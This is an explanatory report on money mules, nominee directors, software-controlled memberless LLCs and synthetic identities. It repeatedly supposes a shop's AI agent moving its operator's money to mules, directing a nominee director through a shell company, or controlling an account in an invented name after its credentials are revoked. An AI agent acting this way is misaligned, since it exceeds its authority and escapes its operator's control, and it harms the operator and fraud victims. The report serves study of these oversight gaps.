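A recruiter who operates the account directly does not need the holder's continuing obedience. In the survey, 21% of respondents had given someone access to an online bank or financial account for payment. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes an extreme case. According to investigators, a group recruited women with temporary protection in Spain, had them accompanied while they opened bank accounts, and sent them back to Ukraine soon afterwards. The group then used the accounts to move money through online gambling sites. Police identified 55 victims and arrested 12 suspects, and 153 accounts across 11 countries were frozen, identified or blocked. The accounts were in the women's names, but after the first few days the women had almost nothing to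 do with them. A holder could still ask her bank to cancel the logins, if she knew what was happening and felt safe enough.

### How quickly the money leaves

*Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, traced what happens to money after it reaches a mule's account. Lloyds Bank provided anonymised records of £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules over the eight weeks from 17 June to 11 August 2024. The study covered authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks people into sending money themselves, as happened to Fiona Philipp.

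Nearly 28% of the value the mules received left their accounts within 15 minutes, and a further 25% left within an hour. Less than 15% remained after 24 hours. If £1,000 moved at the average rate, about £720 would remain after 15 minutes, about £470 after an hour and less than £150 after 24 hours.

| Time since the money arrived | Share that has left | Share still in the account | Remaining from £1,000 |
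|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 28% | About 72% | About £720 |
| 1 hour | About 53% | About 47% | About £470 |
| 24 hours | More than 85% | Less than 15% | Less than £150 |

The money leaves the account fastest in the first 15 minutes, at about 1.9% of the original sum per minute. The rate falls to about 0.6% a minute over the next 45 minutes and averages no more than about 0.03% a minute over the following 23 hours. A bank that blocks the account after 15 minutes instead of an hour therefore saves about a quarter of the original sum, while an hour's delay late in the first day loses very little on average.

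Suppose an AI agent sends its operator's money to a mule at noon and the operator notices at one o'clock. Even if every credential stops working immediately, about half the money will probably have left the mule's account already.

Most of the money (57%) left through Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant bank transfers, in payments averaging £532. Another 18% left through debit card purchases averaging £107, 11% through transfers between accounts and 10% as cash. Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so Westmore and Owen suggest that some of the proceeds go on everyday living expenses instead of reaching the organisers. Other card payments went to money transfer companies and currency exchanges, which may have sent the funds abroad. Purchases at large cryptocurrency exchanges came to £54,049, less than 1% of the total.

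These records cover only one transfer, and the money often moves through several accounts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed 140 fraud cases with 22 firms. Criminals usually cashed out between the second and fifth account, according to the FCA's *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more*. Money that has left the first mule's account may therefore still be in another bank account, where someone could freeze it if they found it in time.

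About 60% of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. This is consistent with the Ipsos survey, in which 74% of activities used an existing personal bank account. The bank may well have checked the identity of such an account's holder long before the muling began.

Westmore and Owen warn that data from one bank may be biased, and they checked their findings against published research and eight interviews where they could. Lloyds also funded the study. The records cover only mules the bank had identified, so if rapid transfers help a bank spot mules, undetected mule accounts may hold money for longer than these figures suggest. Account ages may also differ at newer banks, which have fewer long-standing customers.

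### How involvement ends

Professionals in the Ipsos study regarded intervention by banks or the police as a main way out of muling. Police said they arrested some mules and gave "cease and desist" notices to people with limited involvement, warning them that they may be prosecuted if they do it again. Several of the mules, however, had stopped hearing from their recruiters. One moved £2,000, was paid £500 and was never asked to move money again. People who work for an AI agent might likewise assume the job is over when they stop hearing from it after revocation, and see no reason to contact its operator.

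In the survey, 30% of those who had acted as mules reported no consequences. Some interviewees lost their bank accounts and had trouble finding work or housing because of fraud markers, which are warnings that financial firms can see. One bank closed a mule's account without explanation. She asked for her credit file, which gave the reason as "misuse of facilities", but she still did not understand what she had done wrong.

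### Why password thieves need mules

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2010) argued that a thief who has the password to a bank account needs a mule more than another password. They based their argument on Regulation E, a US rule that makes banks bear most of the loss from unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports the loss promptly is liable for no more than $50.

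This rule would be ruinous if customers could easily make transfers that were both untraceable and irreversible. A dishonest customer could send her savings to a second account of her own, claim that a thief had done it, and get the bank to repay her. Banks therefore have to be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. For irreversible payments, they demand stronger evidence that the customer agreed, such as a signature given in person. A thief with only a password can move the money, but the bank can take it back when the customer complains.

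A mule lets a thief turn a reversible transfer of stolen money into an irreversible one. The thief sends the money to the mule's account, and the mule personally authorises a payment that sends most of it on. Florêncio and Herley later illustrated this with a theft of $9,000 in which the mule keeps 10%.

| Party | Gain or loss before discovery | Gain or loss after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Customer whose password was stolen | −$9,000 | $0 |
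| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

After the theft is discovered, the customer gets her money back and the bank reverses the $9,000 payment to the mule. The mule has already sent $8,100 of it to the thief and now owes that amount, so in effect the thief has stolen from the mule. If the mule cannot pay, a bank bears the loss.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that the amount thieves can steal depends on how many mules they can recruit and how much each can send. A simple formula expresses this limit. Let *C* be the number of accounts that thieves can enter and *v* the amount they can take from each. Let *M* be the number of mules and *s* the amount each can send on before a bank stops them. The most the thieves can keep, *T*, is then

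*T* = min(*C* × *v*, *M* × *s*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. With 10,000 stolen passwords and $2,000 available in each account, the first amount is $20 million. With 100 mules who can each send $9,000, the second is $900,000, so the thieves can keep at most $900,000. Halving the number of stolen passwords would change nothing, but halving the number of mules would reduce the limit to $450,000. The supply of passwords would begin to matter only if it fell below 450.

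*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) presents evidence that mules were scarce. A Cisco report had estimated that there could be up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Other researchers had observed a single network of infected computers capture 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. If each mule handled one transfer, as the journalist Brian Krebs had found was usual, thieves would have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use all of those passwords. Sellers also offered stolen credentials for no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts, which suggests that emptying an account was much harder than getting into it.

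The prices are the weakest part of this evidence because they were asking prices in anonymous markets, and Florêncio and Herley acknowledged that they knew of no published account of a completed sale. In earlier work they had attributed the low prices to the number of cheats in those markets, which would lower prices even if mules were plentiful. The evidence that transfers were reversed is stronger. Banks recovered $1.8 million of the $2 million that thieves took from one US company, and $147,000 of $217,000 from another, so thieves could not always keep the money they moved out of an account.

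Florêncio and Herley's claim covers only thefts of bank passwords from US consumers. Their argument is persuasive for those thefts, although the formula treats *M* as fixed. If recruiters could use software to find and persuade mules cheaply, *M* would rise, and the number of stolen passwords could become the limit again.

### When victims make the payment themselves

The first half of this argument applies less to authorised push payment fraud, where the fraudster has less need of a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. The victim sends the money, so the fraudster does not need a password. The payment is also harder to reverse because the bank has followed its own customer's instruction, as Barclays did for Mrs Philipp.

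Fraudsters still use mules because they need an account to receive the money, and one in their own name would lead the police to them. Fast transfers also help them. Faster Payments carried 96% of these frauds in the UK in 2024, according to banking industry figures that Westmore and Owen cite. By the time a victim realises what has happened, the money may have passed through several accounts.

In the formula, the number of people deceived replaces *C*, and the amount each sends replaces *v*. The limit set by mules still applies when the money has to pass through their accounts, but not when a fraudster persuades the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it directly, as happens in some investment and romance frauds.

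In Florêncio and Herley's example, the mule ends up in debt because the bank reverses the first payment. If nobody reverses it, the victim bears the loss unless someone reimburses her. In 2024, the UK introduced new reimbursement requirements for payment firms, which give firms a stronger reason to stop these payments. Experts told Westmore and Owen that they expected criminals to use debit cards more as firms tightened controls on transfers.

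### What the official counts measure

No official count of money mules exists. The FCA asked 35 banks and payment firms how many people had their accounts closed on suspicion of muling. The total was 184,935 in 2023, 233,269 in 2024 and 238,396 in 2025, rising 26% in 2024 but only 2% in 2025. The FCA cautions that the increase could reflect customer growth and better detection rather than a larger share of customers acting as mules. The people counted were not necessarily convicted, and the total may include the same person more than once if several firms closed that person's accounts.

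According to LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules*, personal accounts made up about 92% of the closures. In 2025, 85,425 of the customers were aged 25 or under, but the sharpest increase was among people in their forties, from 25,760 to 37,274. Warnings aimed only at students would miss many of the people firms now suspect.

Cifas, a British fraud prevention body, counts cases that its members record in a shared database. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, up 69% from a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of this rise to better detection and a new filing category for muling that Cifas introduced in 2025.

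Cifas' figures suggest that the new category had a large effect. An increase of 69% to about 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas reported more than 22,000 cases in the new category for all of 2025. If the two figures cover the same kind of case, there were about 14,300 in the second half of 2025, and the count fell slightly in early 2026 compared with those six months.

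The Irish banks' figure of more than €7 million is the amount of money that passed through mule accounts in 12 months, so it cannot be compared directly with British counts of people or cases.

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates the European Money Mule Action (EMMA), a series of joint operations that began in 2016. EMMA's results count people whom police and banks identified during particular weeks or months. The European Banking Federation (2021) published results for the seventh operation. Its *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) covers the eighth, and its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* (2023) covers the ninth. The loss estimate for 2023 comes from *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023), published by AEB, Spain's banking association.

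| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Losses prevented (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | €67.5 million |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | €17.5 million |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | €32 million |

The number of mules identified fell by more than half between 2021 and 2022, but this does not show that muling became less common, because the operations ran at different times and for different periods, and their results depend on how hard the participating countries looked. There was about one arrest for every ten people identified in 2021 and 2023, compared with more than one for every four in 2022.

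Police found one recruiter for every 57 mules in 2021 and one for every 23 in 2023. One recruiter can enlist many people, but recruiters are also harder to find because the bank's records contain the mule's name and not the recruiter's. Longer investigations can reach them. Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes a case in which Romanian authorities worked with French and British counterparts against a group that had recruited hundreds of mules and made at least €3 million, mainly by sending fake business emails. British police arrested seven suspects, and Romanian authorities took preventative measures against another 13.

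## Nominee directors and shareholders

A company can receive money and pass it on, as a mule does. The company is the bank's customer, and people have to act for it. If its registered directors and shareholders are nominees, an investigator who checks the register finds them and not the person they act for, just as an investigator who checks a bank statement finds the mule.

FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* calls the person who instructs a nominee the nominator. A nominee director routinely does a director's work on the nominator's direct or indirect instructions. A nominee shareholder votes as the nominator wishes, collects dividends for the nominator, or both. Acting for someone once does not usually make a person a nominee, so contractor B, who booked a hall for the shop's launch, isn't one.

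Many nominees do lawful, routine work. Every Singapore company needs at least one director who lives there, as 3E Accounting's *What do ACRA's new rules mean for Singapore businesses in 2025?* explains, so a foreign business without staff in the country may hire a resident for the post. A large investor in a listed company may put a director on the board to represent its interests. By contrast, FATF's guidance describes a "signature for sale", where the nominee has no real connection with the company and no knowledge or control of it. People in financial hardship sometimes sign for bogus companies for payment, often without a written contract, and may later face coercion. Their position resembles that of the mules in the Ipsos study.

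### The register and the private documents

A corporate service provider is a firm that forms companies and supplies them with addresses and directors. Suppose the shop's agent pays one to set up Lantern Ltd, a separate company for evening events. Dana, who works for the provider, becomes Lantern's only director, and a subsidiary of the provider holds all its shares. The agent then sends $8,000 of the operator's money to a bank account in Lantern's name.

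Private documents connect Lantern to the operator. In a declaration of trust, the registered shareholder states that it holds the shares for someone else. A nominee agreement sets out whose instructions the director will follow and what she is paid. The company's bank mandate lists the people who may order payments.

| Record | Entry for Lantern | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Dana is the director and the subsidiary holds the shares | Anyone, in many countries |
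| Declaration of trust | The subsidiary holds the shares for the operator | The subsidiary and the operator |
| Nominee agreement | Dana acts on the operator's instructions | Dana, the provider and the operator |
| Bank mandate | Dana may order payments | Lantern and its bank |

Several parties can therefore direct Lantern. Dana can order a payment because the mandate lists her. The subsidiary can vote to replace Dana. The operator can tell the subsidiary how to vote, because the subsidiary holds the shares on trust for it. Nominators sometimes overlook that, under English law, a nominee director owes her duties to the company and must exercise independent judgement, so Dana may refuse an instruction to send the $8,000 to a stranger. If she obeys, the bank will normally pay, because she is the person on the mandate.

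Revoking the agent's credentials changes none of these records. With the documents in the table, the operator can still prove its identity to the provider, have the shares transferred and appoint its own director. But if the agent had agreed that Dana would take instructions from whoever wrote from a particular email address, the operator would have no document to show her, and anyone who still had access to that mailbox could keep giving her orders.

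### Why the company outlasts whoever set it up

A company is a legal person, separate from its directors and shareholders. It owns its property, owes its debts and can sue in its own name. Lantern continues to exist if the agent shuts down, the provider closes or Dana resigns. If she resigned, the $8,000 would still belong to Lantern, but nobody could give the bank a valid order until the shareholder appointed another director.

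If Lantern were a UK company, its director could apply to have it struck off the register, or the registrar could strike it off after concluding that it had stopped doing business. If it could not pay its debts, a liquidator could sell what it owned, pay creditors as far as the money went and have the company dissolved. The registrar usually begins to suspect that a company is inactive when it misses a filing, and a new company's first annual statement is not due for about a year.

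Letting an unwanted company lapse also makes its money harder to recover, because whatever a UK company still owns when it is dissolved passes to the Crown. If an operator ignored Lantern until the registrar struck it off, the company might have to be restored to the register before anyone could reclaim the $8,000.

Inactivity is sometimes deliberate. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) defines a shelf company as one that someone incorporates and then leaves dormant, with inactive shareholders and directors. A shell company, by contrast, may be in use but has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. Lantern would be a shell if it held no events and only passed money on.

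### How criminals use nominees

The Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions. With FATF, it analysed 106 cases of hidden ownership, a large majority of which involved nominees. Informal nominees, or "straw men", were a particular problem. These were spouses, children, other relatives and business associates who lent their names, so regulators often had no professional to inspect.

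Owners seldom gave up all direct control, and in most of the cases they combined it with intermediaries acting for them. An owner who keeps a bank login or a stake somewhere in the chain may leave a trace that investigators can find despite the nominee's name.

Most cases also involved professionals. FATF and Egmont Group judged about half of the intermediaries complicit, while many others helped through ignorance or carelessness. Corporate service providers were the most involved in setting up companies and accounts, but they seldom designed the schemes. They tended to carry out requests from a client or another intermediary, often in another country. Only four intermediaries across all the cases spotted and reported something suspicious. An AI agent that ordered a company by email would look to such a provider much like any other distant client.

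These were cases that authorities had already uncovered, so they do not show what share of nominee arrangements are criminal. They are better evidence of how people use nominees for concealment.

### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an investigation that stopped at the nominee. Someone used a New Zealand shell company in a deal to move arms from North Korea to Iran. GT Group, a service provider, had set up the company, and New Zealand law required only one director, who could be a nominee. A court convicted the nominee director, Lu Zhang, on 74 counts. When the book appeared in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the deal.

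The three political scientists tested how easily a stranger could obtain such a company and whether service providers established who their customers were, as international standards require. Sharman recounts on the Global Anticorruption Blog (2014) that they invented 21 identities and wrote to providers, posing as consultants looking for a confidential company. Some identities appeared to pose little risk, while others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions of the email at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails.

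The working paper by Findley and colleagues covers more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification. This includes 22% that asked for no identity documents at all and 26% that asked for some proof of identity but less than the standard required, such as an uncertified copy of a passport.

To the researchers' surprise, providers in tax havens and developing countries complied more often than those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and Britain. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) report the same pattern in *Anonymous shell companies*. One plausible explanation is that outside pressure had made havens regulate the firms that form companies, while several rich countries had left theirs largely unregulated.

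Providers were also slow to react to obvious signs of crime. In the working paper, reminding providers of the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them ask for certified documents much less often. The one exception Allred and colleagues found was that firms in tax havens did respond to emails that invoked international law.

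If each reply had an independent 48% chance of omitting the proper check, a client with five replies would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.52⁵) of finding at least one lax provider. Real replies are not independent, because firms in one country follow similar rules and habits. Even so, an average compliance rate of about half offers little protection when a client can ask another provider, and software makes it easy to contact many.

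In the experiment, the researchers asked for offers but did not complete the purchases, so a provider that requested nothing at first might have wanted a passport before taking payment. The percentages also describe only replies, and some of the firms that stayed silent may have been refusing. Several articles report different counts from the same research programme, such as the 1,264 firms in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), so it would be a mistake to add the counts together.

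The first emails also date from 2011 and 2012, before most of the rules described below. The team later repeated the experiment, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds with a dataset of changes in countries' rules between 1990 and 2015, because providers may not become stricter when the law does.

### What the registers reveal in late 2026

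Countries base their rules on FATF's Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies. In March 2022, FATF added definitions of nominator and nominee to it. Countries must now use at least one of three measures against the misuse of nominees: require nominees to disclose their status and their nominator, require them to hold a licence, or prohibit nominee arrangements. A country that chooses disclosure should make a person's nominee status public, according to Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024). FATF's guidance suggests that this could be as simple as putting an asterisk beside the director's name.

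The result for Lantern would depend on where the agent had formed it.

| Place of formation | Main rule | What an honest filing would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Directors and people with significant control verify their identity | That Dana is a real person, and who controls Lantern through its shares |
| United States | Domestic companies no longer report owners to the federal government | Nothing in the federal database |
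| European Union | Central registers hold owners' names, with restricted access | The owners and, under the new regulation, the nominator |
| Singapore | Companies report nominees and nominators to the registrar | That Dana is a nominee, and for whom |

**United Kingdom.** The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced compulsory identity verification. Companies House (2025), the UK registrar, explains that since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before forming or joining a company. Existing directors and "people with significant control", who include anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, have a 12-month transition period.

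That period ends on 17 November 2026. By the end of June, 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told the registrar that they were verified, according to Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). The rest had not necessarily broken the law, since individual due dates vary within the year. Linklaters' *Compulsory identity verification rollout to begin on 18 November 2025* lists companies that act as directors among the groups whose checks will start later, and Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks* reports that checks on people who file documents for companies won't begin before November 2026.

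Verification makes it harder to appoint an invented director or use a stranger's name, but it does much less to stop a willing nominee. Dana would pass, just as a mule passes a bank's identity check, because she is who she claims to be. The operator's name would have to come from the other part of the regime, because UK law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for. Somebody who knew about the declaration of trust would have to report it.

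**United States.** The Corporate Transparency Act once required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced that FinCEN was removing this duty for US companies and US persons, and would delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and even they may leave out owners who are US persons.

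Some states do not ask who owns a company when it is formed, so state registers may not help an investigator find the person behind an American company like Lantern. The investigator would have to start with the company's bank, its tax records or the service provider.

EU law used to require member states to let the public see who owned companies. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement, and several countries closed their registers to the public, according to Moody's *Accessing beneficial ownership information in a changing regulatory landscape*. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups whose work concerns money laundering are presumed to have one, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

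Countries are still changing who can see their registers of beneficial owners. Estonia's e-Business Register announced in *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* that only authorised users would be able to see owners' data from that date. Kyckr's *EU UBO register access 6AMLD guide 2026* reports that Czechia closed its public register in December 2025, and that from 10 November 2026 registers will have 12 working days to answer a request for access. A supplier who was only curious about who was behind Lantern might not qualify for access.

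A separate anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, goes further on nominees. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) describes a duty to disclose nominee arrangements, including the nominator and the nominator's beneficial owners. This would link Dana to the operator and the operator to its owners. The rules can also apply to non-EU companies that buy property in the EU or, in some cases, do business with EU companies.

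**Singapore.** Singapore combines disclosure with supervision of the firms that supply nominees. Since 9 June 2025, corporate service providers have had to be registered and to vet nominee directors, according to *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024* by ACRA, the country's company registrar. A registered provider must arrange the appointment of anyone who acts as a nominee director by way of business and must judge them fit and proper, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024 to come into effect*.

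Companies must also tell ACRA who their nominees are and whom they act for. Existing companies had until 31 December 2025 to do so, according to Mercator's *Singapore enhanced requirements for controller and nominee registers*. This regime is the most informative of the four for a case like Lantern's, and it gives the registrar a supervised firm to question if an entry looks wrong. It would still miss an informal nominee, such as a cousin who signs as director and tells the registrar that he acts for himself.

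### Software as the controller

If the agent had been sending Dana her instructions, a truthful provider might not know whose name to report. FATF defines a nominator as an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person, which excludes software. But the definition includes indirect instructions, so an operator that lets its agent direct a nominee could be the nominator. If the operator has never heard of Lantern, the provider can report only the name the agent gave, which may be wrong or belong to nobody.

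Most company laws require at least one human director. The UK requires one, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every member of a corporation's board to be human. An AI agent therefore cannot be the registered director, but a nominee can fill the post while the agent makes the decisions, and the registrar would see only a properly appointed human. A nominee who signed everything without thinking would breach her duty of independent judgement and could be personally liable for the result.

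In English law, a shadow director is a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow, and who can owe some of a director's duties. The word "person" again excludes software. A court might treat the agent's operator as the shadow director if the operator knew what the agent was doing, but this would be harder if the operator had tried to switch the agent off.

### Companies without members

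The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let software do without a nominee. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of business whose owners are called members. An LLC needs no board of directors, and its members can settle almost everything about how it runs in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, relies on this flexibility. The construction has three steps:

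1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person withdraws, and the agreement provides that the LLC will continue without members.

The software controls an LLC, which is a legal person though the software is not. Through the LLC, it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Bayern calls this basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it". He also relies on the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts judge a company's internal arrangements by the law of the state that formed it, so one permissive state could be enough for the whole country. It is unclear how far other countries would tolerate such new uses of a foreign business form (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016).

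The third step is the doubtful one because LLC statutes commonly require an LLC to dissolve after a set period without members, such as 90 days. Bayern's argument requires a state where the operating agreement can override that rule.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the technique works and considers it dangerous. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest, and he notes that software can hide what it is behind a company's identity. He identifies four weaknesses in the law. Software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and a company can move quickly to another country's or state's rules. Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they create. States also compete to attract companies, which discourages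 any one of them from imposing controls. Congress later created a federal ownership database that might have helped the government learn who controls American companies, but it no longer covers them.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, doubts the legal premise that the LLC statutes give software this route to personhood. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies to the broader objection that courts would find some way to prevent that result. Critics had suggested that judges would think his reading too far outside legal experience, fear a takeover by robots, or hold that the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern finds none of these arguments convincing as a reading of the statutes.

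Bayern's argument is stronger if courts apply the statutes literally. But judges also consider what the legislature intended, and a legislature that gave members great freedom to arrange their business presumably expected LLCs to have members. If an LLC had defrauded someone and no human could be held responsible, a judge would have a strong reason to read the statute narrowly.

No court is known to have upheld a memberless LLC run by software, and no registry is known to have knowingly approved one. A successful filing would prove little, because an official could register such a company without learning that software was to run it. Delaware, for instance, requires an LLC's name and its registered agent (the local contact who receives legal papers), but not its operating agreement.

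A memberless LLC would also have trouble using its legal powers. A US bank normally has to identify at least one human who controls a company before opening an account for it, and an LLC that had removed every human would have nobody to name. It could hold cryptocurrency, which needs no bank, or hire someone like Dana.

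## Synthetic and borrowed identities

Dana agreed to be Lantern's director, and anyone with a question about the company can call her. An account can also be in the name of someone who never agreed to it or who doesn't exist. Lenders long disagreed about what to call fraud that uses invented people, so they classified similar cases differently. According to the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, the US central bank brought together 12 fraud experts in late 2020 to agree on a definition. The definition, which the Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* dates to April 2021, describes synthetic identity fraud as combining pieces of personal information to "fabricate a person or entity" and using the fabricated identity dishonestly for gain.

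Some parts of a synthetic identity may be real. A fraudster might attach a stranger's Social Security number, which the US government uses to record a person's earnings, to an invented name and date of birth, so that the combination matches no real person. Someone using a stolen identity passes as a real person without her consent, as happens to the "unknowing" mules in the Home Office's categories, while the owner of a lent identity consents to its use.

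| Identity | Whose details | Does that person know? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Real and invented details that together match nobody | There is nobody to know | "Martin Hale" has a bank account but was never born |
| Stolen | A real person's | Not at first | A thief opens an account as a schoolteacher, using her leaked details |
| Lent | A real person's | Yes | A man lets a stranger apply for jobs in his name for a monthly fee |

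Lending an identity goes further than acting as a nominee. Dana signs Lantern's documents herself, whereas the man in the table lets somebody else pass as him.

### How a fictitious borrower becomes credible

Lenders rarely meet their borrowers, so they decide largely on records, above all the credit file, in which a credit bureau collects what other lenders have reported about a person. A file is good evidence that earlier lenders dealt with someone under that name, but weaker evidence that the person exists, because those lenders mostly relied on records too. Once one company accepts a fictitious customer, its reports make the next company more likely to accept that customer, even if nobody has ever seen them.

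Repayments make a fictitious borrower look more trustworthy. A Federal Reserve paper summarised by Biometric Update describes fictitious borrowers with good credit histories who then "bust out", spending all the credit available to them. A good history predicts repayment among real people partly because defaulting has lasting consequences for them. A court can seize their wages, and they will need to borrow again under the same name. Whoever controls a fictitious borrower can default and lose only the name.

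### What changes when there is no holder

Suppose the shop's agent controlled $3,000 in a bank account in the name of Martin Hale and instructed the bank directly, using Hale's login. The operator could tell contractor A that the agent no longer acted for it, and Dana could refuse an instruction she thought improper, but nobody can warn, question or persuade Martin Hale. Only the bank can stop the payments, on its own initiative or because the police or a court require it to, and it needs some reason to look at the account.

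That reason is often a complaint. The schoolteacher whose identity was stolen may get a bill for a loan she never took out, and she will call the lender. Hale's bills go to an address his controller chose. If his Social Security number belongs to a real person, she may notice nothing for years, because the account isn't in her name.

A fictitious holder has drawbacks for the controller as well. Hale can't visit a branch to prove who he is, and he can't go to court for his money if the bank freezes it. If the bank insists on meeting him, the controller has to find someone to play the part, and the police can question that person.

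### Why the losses are hard to count

If Hale borrows $5,000 and stops paying, the lender sends reminders, gets no answer and eventually writes the loan off. It does the same when a real borrower loses his job and moves away without leaving an address. Unless the lender investigates, it will record both as ordinary bad debts.

Estimates of losses from synthetic identities depend heavily on method. In 2021, Thomson Reuters cited one estimate that they cost US lenders up to $6 billion, and another that they accounted for 10% to 15% of charge-offs (debts a lender no longer expects to collect) in a typical portfolio of unsecured loans. To calculate that share, someone has to review failed loans and judge which borrowers never existed. Suppose a lender examined 1,000 such loans of equal size and found 100 borrowers who were certainly fictitious and 50 who were doubtful. It could report 10% or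 15%, depending on whether it counted the doubtful ones. A national total also requires an assumption about lenders whose loans nobody has examined.

Larger, more recent figures may measure something else. The consulting firm Deloitte projects that fraud using generative AI could cost $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, according to Chmiel (2026), in *Three AI Shifts and a $40 Billion Fraud Problem*, which implies growth of about 34% a year. But Deloitte defines this fraud by the tool the criminal used, so its projection would include a phone call in a cloned voice and leave out a fictitious borrower invented without AI. It therefore can't be used to update the $6 billion figure.

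### Matching applicants against government records

The most direct way to test an identity like Hale's is to ask the agency that issued the number. A 2018 law directed the Social Security Administration (SSA) to offer such a check. The SSA's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* describes the resulting paid service for financial institutions and their contractors. With the customer's signed consent, a lender submits a name, date of birth and number. The SSA compares them with its records and answers yes or no, with a warning if the number's owner has died.

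A failed match doesn't prove fraud, since a woman who changed her surname when she married and never told the SSA may fail to match. In 2025 the agency said it would work on more informative results for failed matches. It also cut its annual fees by about 25%, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Frank on Fraud's *SSA Slashes Identity Check Cost 40% To Increase Adoption* gives the same figure, despite the 40% in its title.

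The service still costs large lenders much less per check. PolicyRisk's *SSA slashes SSN check fees* lists annual fees, effective 7 April 2025, of $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks and $5,878,125 for up to 200 million, the largest tier. At full use, a check costs 51 cents in the smallest tier and about 3 cents in the largest. A small lender with 200 applicants a year would pay $25.50 for each.

Early take-up was poor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no significant increase in users between fiscal year 2022, when enrolment opened, and December 2023. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) raised its fees in July 2023, it collected less. By the end of fiscal year 2023, the service had cost about $58 million and recovered about $25 million. The law requires users to cover the cost (SSA, *Notice of Tier Subscription Expansion and Fee Decrease*), so the fewer lenders enrol,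 the more each has to pay.

### Documents and faces made with AI

Banks that open accounts online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant. A liveness test is software that checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture or recording, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head. These checks are most useful when convincing fakes of both the document and the face are expensive to make.

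Generative AI has made these fakes cheaper to produce. FinCEN issued an alert in November 2024 after banks reported more suspected deepfakes, including AI-altered identity documents. In October 2025, FATF (2025) announced a study of how criminals can exploit generative AI and AI agents, and it published *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* that December. Plenitude Consulting's summary, *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026), reports that criminals are using deepfakes to get past biometric checks and are opening accounts with identities that mix real and fabricated data. FATF's warning concerns people who use AI agents for crime, and is not evidence that an agent has opened an account in an invented name on its own initiative.

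The checks also differ in which identities they can catch.

| Check | Synthetic identity | Stolen identity | Lent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with government records | Should fail | Passes | Passes |
| Identity document | Fails unless the forgery is good | Fails unless the thief has the original or a good forgery | Passes |
| Live video | Fails unless a deepfake or an actor succeeds | Fails unless a deepfake or an actor succeeds | Passes if the real person appears |

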